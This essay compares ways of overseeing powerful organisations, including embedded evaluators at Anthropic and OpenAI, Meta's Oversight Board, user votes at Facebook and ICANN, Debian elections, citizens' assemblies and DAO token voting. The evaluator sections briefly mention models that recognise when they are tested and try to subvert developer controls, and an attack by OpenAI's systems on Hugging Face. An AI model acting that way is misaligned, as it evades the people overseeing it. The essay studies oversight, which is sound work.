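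A smaller experiment inside DeepMind went better for a while. In 2016 its health division appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers, gave them money to commission outside work and let them publish. Their two annual reports included some criticism of the division. The panel ended after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health division. The reviewers had been free to publish, but their panel belonged to a unit that the parent company could reorganise.

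Independence from Google might not have changed what DeepMind did. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the post that explained the new principles. Perhaps he would have decided differently if DeepMind had been independent. It is equally possible that he had changed his mind, in which case only reviewers with their own authority could have held DeepMind to its earlier position.

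### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have since turned to reviewers who work for an outside organisation but sit in the developer's offices. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that month.

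Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's controls, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues that no test of a final version could have caught that summer's attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose earlier in development.

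EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools to six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish its risk assessments and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

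OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

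The table compares Meta's Oversight Board with two of these arrangements.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The Oversight Board picks members; trustees appoint them | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI invited Transluce and must approve its staff |
| Who pays | A trust that Meta funds | METR takes no fee for its assessment, but gets free use of models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
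| Cases | Its own choice among appeals, plus referrals | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | One set of internal tests, for six weeks |
| Information | Answers to its questions | Internal data, tools and staff interviews | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Binding rulings | On single posts | None | None |
| Publication | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, but nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

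The evaluators see much more than the Oversight Board does but can compel much less. OpenAI's assessors also see less than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, which will probably deter employees with complaints about management from coming forward.

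OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's final report will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it easier to judge whether access grows.

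### What METR found and could not show

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic was a test of the right to publish. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

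METR could share its main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers would have seen a thin argument without knowing that evidence had been removed.

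An earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, went more smoothly. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about how fast a company's research is going is often more commercially valuable than evidence about its safeguards.

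The redactions soon led Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, to ask Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. Anthropic had already shown METR the evidence in confidence, so any objection to doing the same for the committee would have to rest on the risk of leaks, which is greater in a parliament but may still be manageable.

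Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check because its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed the ties and the fact that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. It also depends on the companies for free model access and tokens, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering.

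METR's published work is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that it won't criticise Anthropic. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the text did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can disagree with METR and carry on.

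### Audits required by law

Illinois's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. A company can let a contract lapse after a bad report but can't cancel a statute, so the law offers protection that Meta's trust and the evaluators' contracts don't.

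However, an annual audit doesn't suit decisions about particular models. If a developer releases a model every two months, the audit could review some of them almost a year after release. It is better for checking whether the company follows its published safety procedures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. A company could use both, with evaluators watching decisions as they happen and auditors checking each year whether the company gave the evaluators what it had promised.

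Companies hire and pay their own financial auditors, which can make the auditors less willing to challenge them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to those companies, and put a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor.

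AI developers may be about to repeat the mistake. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture, a consulting firm, also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. It has the staff to do work that METR can't, but it would have more to lose from an angry client. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A levy on all large developers, distributed by a public body, could pay for many more evaluators without letting any developer choose its own.

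### Building a reviewer that can change a decision

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI has partly connected findings to decisions. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can also take disputes about access there. The committee can halt a release. Evaluators have no such authority, but they give the committee knowledge that members with other jobs lack.

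Anthropic could do the same for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who also need expert advice on AI safety. The charter could give them the right to receive every METR report in full and to meet the evaluators without managers in the room.

A developer could also give evaluators a limited binding power, modelled on the Oversight Board's power over single posts. For example, if evaluators objected to a release in writing, the company would have to wait until its directors had voted on the objection and recorded their reasons. This would delay the release by days rather than months and leave the decision with people who know the business. It would also stop managers from hiding a warning from the directors.

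Disputes over redactions also need an independent referee. The company has good reasons to protect some secrets but an obvious incentive to redact too much, and the evaluator can't prove that it has done so without revealing the secret. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but they don't specify who decides when the two disagree. An outside lawyer with technical advisers could read the disputed passages and rule within a week. The same person could limit delays to publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators describe them. That is sensible for a security hole, but much less so for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

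## Votes by users and members, and panels chosen by lot

The public has no say in choosing METR's evaluators, Anthropic's trustees or the members of Meta's Oversight Board, although all of them are meant to protect the public. An organisation can instead let the people it affects vote on its rules or leaders. Facebook and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, each tried this and gave it up within four years. Debian, a volunteer software project, has done it since the 1990s.

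### Facebook: binding only above 30%

In February 2009 Facebook's users forced it to withdraw new terms of service that seemed to give it permanent rights over their posts. Mark Zuckerberg responded by offering them a chance to comment and vote on two replacement documents. The company said it would be bound by the result if more than 30% of active users took part (Facebook, 2009). Users could not vote on product decisions. Later policy changes would go to a vote only if enough users commented on them (7,000, according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line*).

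| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old rules | Adopted the new rules and ended voting |

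Facebook waived its turnout threshold in the first vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that the election wouldn't count, but the company then announced that it would accept the result anyway. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) gives the vote in favour as 74.4%. According to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, Facebook's general counsel said that the company would lower the threshold. Three years later, however, it was still 30%.

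In June 2012 the voters disagreed with Facebook, and this time the company applied the turnout threshold. Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the announcement that the result was only advisory. That December, voters again disagreed with the company, over proposals that included abolishing the votes, and the result was again only advisory. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reported that Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the December ballot. Fewer than 0.1% of them voted.

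Facebook followed its published rules in 2012 and had a reasonable argument for doing so. The 589,141 people who voted for the old rules in December were self-selected, and nobody knows whether the other billion users agreed with them. Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, also argued that regulators now held the company to account, since the Federal Trade Commission required regular audits of its privacy practices and Ireland's data protection office had audited it too. But regulators enforce the law, and a company can legally make many choices that its users might dislike.

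The turnout needed for a binding vote also rose with Facebook's user base, while the number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000. A binding vote needed 60 million people when Facebook had 200 million users, and more than 300 million by the end of 2012. A small group could therefore easily force a vote that had no realistic chance of reaching the required turnout. Facebook complained, correctly, that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, but it could have raised the trigger and lowered the turnout threshold. Researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre" in 2009, and the company's later conduct makes that description hard to dispute.

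### ICANN: from a global election to organised groups

The American government set up ICANN in 1998 as a private nonprofit to take over coordinating domain names and internet addresses. In 2000 ICANN let anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address join for free and vote for a director from their region. It had planned for 5,000 to 10,000 members, but 158,000 people applied.

ICANN (2000) reported that 76,502 people completed registration by entering a code that arrived by post, and 34,035 voted. That is a turnout of 44%, far higher than Facebook's, but only among people who had already taken the trouble to register. Several hundred million people used the internet at the time, so about one in ten thousand of them voted.

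Each of the five regions elected one director, so Africa's 130 voters had as much representation as the 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* compares this to a legislature whose second chamber gives every region equal weight. The Center, which observes elections around the world, considered the vote largely open, competitive and transparent. But ICANN's overloaded server had kept an unknown number of people from registering, and the observers found it "virtually impossible" to assess the integrity of the voter list. The Center's representative had also helped to design the election, which is a reason for some caution about its favourable findings.

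ICANN's president, M. Stuart Lynn, opposed holding more such elections. In his *President's Report* (2002), he called voting by a self-selected pool of unknown people "fatally flawed", because an organised group could sign up enough supporters to capture the board. He thought governments had a better claim to speak for the public than a few thousand volunteers. In March 2002 the board declined, by 14 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, to commit itself to another election.

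Karl Auerbach, elected by North American members, cast the only vote against. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) shows that three of the other four elected directors voted with the majority. One of them, Ivan Moura Campos, warned that voting without real participation was at best a smokescreen. Auerbach complained that he and the other elected directors would lose their seats. The elected directors made up about a quarter of the board, and the board could change its own bylaws, so the people who had elected them had no way to save the election.

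ICANN returned to the problem in 2016, when the American government gave up its remaining oversight. This time it gave power to five organised groups, together called the Empowered Community. They represent the registries that distribute internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, governments, and ordinary users. ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers, including rejecting ordinary changes to the bylaws and inspecting the organisation's records. Under the bylaws ICANN (2016) adopted, the community can remove individual directors without giving a reason, or recall the whole board except the president. It can also enforce its powers under California law, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could not enforce most of their claims.

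The community has rarely used these powers against the board. In June 2025 the users' committee tried to make ICANN hold an overdue review of its accountability. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, describes this as the first attempt to use the community's powers against the organisation. No other group supported it, and the managers of country domains objected that ICANN already held too many reviews. In June 2026 the users' committee tried to block a change to the bylaws and again found no support, according to Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026).

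The community has mainly used its powers to approve changes that the board wanted. At a forum that same month, ICANN (2026) explained that a change to the most protected bylaws needs the support of at least three groups, with no more than one objecting. Two failed petitions show that the users' committee can't block anything alone. Requiring support from several groups protects ICANN from capture by one interest, but it leaves users dependent on groups with different priorities. The board may still avoid unpopular decisions because it knows the groups could remove it, though the petitions aren't evidence of that.

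### Debian: how to count a ranked vote

Debian's roughly 1,000 developers are volunteers who maintain a free operating system. They ratified their constitution in December 1998 and have amended it several times since. Under the version published by Debian (2022), they elect a leader every year, whom they can recall or overrule by a simple majority. They need twice as many votes for as against to overrule the committee that settles technical disputes, and three times as many to amend the constitution. The constitution obliges nobody to do any work, so a leader who loses the volunteers' support has little power.

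Developers rank the options on a ballot instead of choosing one. Every ballot also has a default option, now "None of the above", and ranking an option above the default marks it as acceptable. The count then compares the options in pairs, an approach known as the Condorcet method.

A 2014 vote on adopting a code of conduct shows how this works. Option A let the leader update the code later, while option B required another vote of the developers to change it. The default was to keep discussing. The table uses Debian's published head-to-head counts.

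| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 128 | 141 |
| A against the default | 205 | 72 |
| B against the default | 228 | 53 |

The first step is the quorum. Debian had about 1,000 developers that year, so at least 48 had to rank an option above the default, and both A and B passed easily. Next, each option must beat the default by the required majority, here a simple one. If the code had needed a 3:1 majority, A would have dropped out, because 205 is less than three times 72, while B would have stayed in. Finally, the count compares the remaining options with each other. B beat A by 141 to 128 and won.

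The method needs another rule when every option loses to some other option. Suppose 40 voters rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Debian drops the weakest defeat, the one with the fewest votes on the winning side. Here that is C's defeat of A, so A is left unbeaten and wins. Voters may find this harder to follow than a simple count, but it lets several versions of a proposal compete without splitting their supporters.

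### Why Debian's votes lasted

Debian's quorum is very low. For *N* developers it is 1.5 × √*N*, so an organisation four times the size needs only twice as many votes. Debian (2025) calculated it as about 48 for 1,030 developers. The quorum counts only people who rank an option above the default, so opponents can't help a proposal pass by voting against it, as they can under a turnout rule like Facebook's. Suppose such a rule requires 30% of 1,000 members to vote, and 250 support a proposal while 60 oppose it. If all 310 vote, turnout is 31% and the proposal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 25% and it fails.

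Some of Debian's leadership elections would also have missed the 30% turnout that Facebook required for a binding vote. Turnout fell from 62% in 2000 to 33% in 2026, and was about 28% in 2016 and 2023 (Debian, 2026). If committed volunteers choosing their own leader can't reliably reach 30%, a company can hardly expect casual users to reach it when voting on a privacy policy.

Under Debian's formula, a vote of Facebook's billion users would have required about 47,000 supporters. More than twelve times that many voted to keep Facebook's old rules in December 2012. But the formula would also let one user in 21,000 bind everyone else. Debian can accept a small quorum because it knows who its members are. Developers must have done work for the project that others judged worthwhile, so an outsider can't create a thousand developers the way they might create a thousand email addresses.

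Debian's members also need less time to vote well, because they already understand much of what they are voting on, and they will have to work with the result. On Facebook, if reading the proposals took half an hour, the 300 million people needed for a binding vote would have spent 150 million hours on them, or about 75,000 working years. Each would have had almost no chance of changing the result, so not voting was sensible even for people who cared about privacy.

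An AI company's staff are its closest equivalent to Debian's developers. They are identifiable, know the subject and depend on the outcome. Unlike Debian's volunteers, though, they may own shares and could lose a lot of money by voting for caution. Staff also can't speak for people outside the company. A vote open to all users would face ICANN's problem of telling real people from fake accounts, which AI has made harder.

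### Panels chosen by lot

Sortition reduces the total effort of informed voting by asking a small number of people to study a question on everyone else's behalf. Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random. They then draw a panel from those who accept, so that it matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. This method is called stratified random selection. The panel hears from experts and campaigners, discusses the question in small groups, and votes on recommendations. If 100 people spend 100 hours each, the process takes 10,000 hours of their time.

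If only one person in twenty accepts the invitation, even a stratified panel may have the right number of young women but too many people who enjoy politics. A panel can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 45% of the public holds a view, a random panel of 100 will contain a majority for it about 13% of the time. With 1,000 people this would happen less than once in a thousand draws, but a group that large is harder to teach and organise. Iceland's national forum was about that size and met for only a day.

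Organisers also have a lot of influence, because they choose the question, the experts and the reading. A company that makes these choices itself can steer a panel without interfering in how its members are selected.

British Columbia held one of the first large citizens' assemblies in 2004, to decide whether the Canadian province should change its voting system. In the 2001 election, the Liberals had won 77 of 79 seats with about 58% of the vote. The assembly consisted of a man and a woman from each district, two Indigenous members and an appointed chair. Members spent weekends early in the year learning about voting systems, held 50 public hearings, and deliberated in the autumn. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote. In this system, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members, so each party's share of seats roughly matches its support.

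The government had promised a referendum on whatever the assembly recommended, but to pass, the proposal needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the total vote, so it failed. Four years earlier, the Liberals had won nearly every seat in parliament with almost the same share of the vote.

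Support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009, which made the first result harder to interpret. Surveys in 2005 had found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to back its proposal, partly because they trusted people like themselves. By 2009 the assembly had long since dissolved, and organised campaigns were arguing for and against the proposal. The threshold stopped a reform that most voters had approved in the first referendum, but their support may have been shallow.

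### Ireland: six referendums

Ireland has put more proposals from such bodies to a vote. Its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, combined 66 randomly chosen citizens with 33 politicians and a chair. Later assemblies had 99 citizens, a chair and no politicians. Irish referendums need only a simple majority to pass.

| Proposal | Body that considered it | Year of referendum | Vote in favour |
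|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | Convention | 2015 | 62% |
| Lower minimum age for the president | Convention | 2015 | 27% |
| End of the constitutional ban on blasphemy | Convention | 2018 | 65% |
| End of the constitutional ban on most abortions | Assembly of 2016–18 | 2018 | 66% |
| Wider definition of the family | Assembly on gender equality | 2024 | 32% |
| New clause on care | Assembly on gender equality | 2024 | 26% |

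The two votes in 2015 took place on the same day, on proposals from the same convention. A panel's approval does not guarantee public support. It may not have decided the successful votes either, since polls already showed a majority for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it. The convention's main contribution may have been to give nervous politicians a reason to call the vote.

The abortion assembly is better evidence that a panel can influence politicians. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades. The assembly proposed a broader change than many had expected, with 64% of its members voting to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. The government then proposed allowing it up to 12 weeks, and two thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban. The members' view was close to the public's, although they had spent five weekends on the subject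 and most voters had not.

The 2024 defeats are weaker evidence against panels than they look, because the government had rewritten the assembly's proposals. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's version committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families. Some disability campaigners opposed the new clause for that reason, while other voters found both amendments vague or unnecessary.

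A panel's power depends on what others must do with its result, so even excellent deliberation can change nothing. British Columbia's assembly could put a question on the ballot, but the government had set the threshold for passing it. In Ireland, the government had promised only to respond to the recommendations, and it could drop or reword them. It accepted the convention's proposal for a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 but never held one.

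### What AI developers have tried

In 2023, Anthropic ran its main experiment with public input, Collective Constitutional AI, with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic's Claude models learn partly from a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. The two organizations asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, what those principles should be. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per statement.

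Polis groups together participants who vote alike. The researchers looked for statements with support in every group, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 65% of each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. If 95% of one group and 35% of the other agree, the average is the same but the score is only 0.33. Principles that put individual liberty above the common good, or the reverse, failed because they divided the groups.

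The resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The exercise had a small but real effect on a product in March 2024, when Anthropic added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants voted without the weeks of learning and discussion that a citizens' assembly provides, so the exercise was closer to a survey in which respondents write some of the questions.

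In 2023 OpenAI instead paid others to experiment. Its programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. Some teams built tools for discussion by video or chat, and others tried to turn people's values into instructions for a model. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions. The teams found that participants' opinions could change from day to day and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach. OpenAI then formed a team to work on public input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages as a result and declined to change others.

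Meta's community forums come closest to citizens' assemblies in method. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run them. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again, so researchers can see how opinions change. A 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality had more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries. A 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most accepted chatbots that act like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it's hard to identify a product decision they changed. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta.

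None of these exercises produced a binding result. As of late 2026, neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's lets a panel of users or citizens choose a director, stop a release or amend the charter. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal to give a panel such a power.

Companies have some good reasons for this. A panel of Americans has no obvious right to set rules for users in India, and participants don't bear the legal or financial consequences of a bad recommendation. But a developer could give a panel some power without giving it the final decision. Before the panel meets, the board could promise to adopt any recommendation that wins two thirds of the panel's votes, unless directors reject it within 60 days and publish their reasons. The board would then have to act to block such a recommendation, whereas Ireland's government could let recommendations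 lapse by doing nothing.

A panel chosen by lot would suit questions that can wait several months and depend more on values than on technical knowledge, such as how a model should discuss politics or what it may remember about a user. It would be too slow to decide whether to release a model next week. An outside organiser should choose the experts and write the reading material, and the company should pay for the panel before anyone knows what it will recommend. The panel will dissolve once it has reported, so the charter should also give a permanent body, such as a trust or foundation, the right to enforce the board's promise.

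## Token voting and rules enforced by software

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its money and rules in software, and its members vote with tokens that they can usually buy and sell. The designers of DAOs wanted votes to take effect without anyone's cooperation. By contrast, Facebook's managers decided whether a users' vote counted, and Ireland's government could drop a citizens' assembly's proposal by doing nothing.

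The software runs on a blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on many computers. Programs stored there, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out under conditions written into the code. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in *Management Science*, explains that DAOs are attractive because they largely replace managers with code. Shareholders in an ordinary company have to worry that managers will serve themselves. Because a smart contract pays automatically, a DAO's members also don't need standing to sue, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked.

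### From proposal to payment

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens, and a member wants it to pay a security firm $500,000. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The member first argues for the idea in an online forum. To call a binding vote, they typically need a minimum number of tokens or the backing of people who have them, which deters spam. The formal proposal contains the exact instructions that will move the money.

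Token holders then vote, or delegate their votes to someone who follows the DAO's business. Under a rule that ENS DAO has used, the quorum is 1% of all tokens, here 1 million, and only votes in favour and abstentions count towards it. As at Debian, votes against a proposal don't help it reach the quorum. If there are 900,000 votes in favour, 300,000 against and 50,000 abstentions, the proposal fails because only 950,000 count towards the quorum. With another 50,000 abstentions, it would pass.

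A successful proposal usually waits a few days, a delay known as a timelock, during which anybody can check its instructions for mistakes. The software then makes the payment. But it can only control what is on the blockchain, so it can't make the security firm do good work or make programmers stay.

### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The first large test was an investment fund called The DAO. In May 2016 it finished a token sale that raised about 12 million ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), then worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund. Under its published terms, the code overrode any description of it in ordinary language.

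On 17 June an attacker used a flaw in the code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund. The rules let members leave with their share of the money, and the flaw let the attacker collect the same share repeatedly. The rules also froze withdrawn money for several weeks, so Ethereum's developers and users had time to argue about what to do.

Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter saying that he had only used the terms everyone had accepted. Some people who disliked the attack still opposed a rescue, arguing that a ledger people could rewrite after a bad result offered no more certainty than a bank. Supporters replied that no investor had knowingly agreed to terms that allowed the attack, and that Ethereum's users were free to choose which software to run. An informal poll weighted by ether holdings was heavily in favour of a rescue, but the holders who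 took part had only about 5% of all ether.

The developers wrote a new version of Ethereum that moved the money to a contract that refunded investors. Most of the people whose computers maintained the ledger adopted it on 20 July. Those who refused kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money.

The people who settled the matter had no authority to do so under The DAO's own rules. Final authority lay with the developers who could write new software and the operators, exchanges and users who could accept or refuse it. I think the rescue was reasonable, but it undermined the claim that code had replaced human judgment. People still intervene in this way. DL News reported that in April 2026 Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, took back $71 million from a hacker.

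### How few people decide

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 36 of them, holders must register their tokens before voting, and on average only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. The share of all tokens registered was about 19% at Uniswap and Compound, 4% at ENS and 1.5% at Maker. Many of the unregistered tokens are in exchange accounts, and the exchanges' customers can't vote with them. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

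Madhwal and colleagues measured 54 DAOs in October 2026. The table gives the median for those with usable data.

| Measure | Meaning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Votes cast as a share of all tokens | 4.3% |
| Largest delegate | Share of delegated votes | 41.6% |
| Ten largest delegates | Share of delegated votes | 97.8% |
| Nakamoto coefficient | Fewest delegates who together have half the delegated votes | 2 |
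| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Sum of the squares of the delegates' shares | 0.252 |
| Quorum coalition | Fewest delegates who can meet the quorum | 1 |

If *n* delegates have equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1/*n*, so a value of 0.252 means votes are about as concentrated as if four delegates had equal shares. Votes are more concentrated in Curve, a DAO that runs a currency exchange. Pahari and colleagues found that a single intermediary, Convex, had 53% of Curve's votes, so Curve's Nakamoto coefficient is 1. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 0.53², or 0.28, and would be 0.50 if one other holder had all the remaining votes.

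In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could calculate it, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. That delegate could still lose the vote, but the quorum did not guarantee that anyone else took part. In another 11, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass unless more holders delegated or voted. A DAO in this position may lower its quorum. After a proposal to shut down the lending project Abracadabra failed under a quorum of 3 billion tokens, the project cut the quorum to 300 million in October 2026 and then passed a shutdown proposal (Harrison 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*).

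These figures have weaknesses. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher. On the other hand, one delegate may vote on behalf of thousands of small holders. Fewer than half of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year. Still, the two teams chose their samples differently, and both found that a few large holders were in control.

Some of the concentration comes from delegation, which is meant to help people who lack the time to vote. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) partly attributes the concentration to websites that list delegates in order of voting power, so newcomers see the most powerful ones first.

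Locking up tokens has a similar drawback. Some DAOs let people vote only with tokens they can't sell for a set period. Curve gives full voting power only to tokens locked for four years. This discourages attackers from buying tokens, using the votes to loot the treasury, and then selling the tokens. Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on the DAOs that use locking. But many holders want the income from locking while still being able to sell, so they hand their tokens to intermediaries such as Convex, which lock them up and keep the votes.

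Concentrated control is not unusual in itself. Anthropic's founders, for example, have 50.1% of the general votes. But their identities are public, the company's directors have legal duties, and nobody can buy the founders' votes on an exchange in a couple of days.

### Compound: buying a majority

Compound, a lending service whose members control its treasury, came close to losing $24 million to a group of large token holders in July 2024. The group, called the Golden Boys and led by an investor known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, about 5% of the treasury, into an investment product it had designed. Members had already rejected the idea in May and earlier in July, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack*.

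The third vote opened late on a Thursday and closed on Sunday. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Members accused a small group of buying large numbers of tokens to force it through. The winning side had about 7% of Compound's 10 million tokens, and the proposal would have failed if 24,278 votes had switched sides. Those votes were worth about $1.2 million at the price implied by the proposal, a twentieth of the $24 million at stake.

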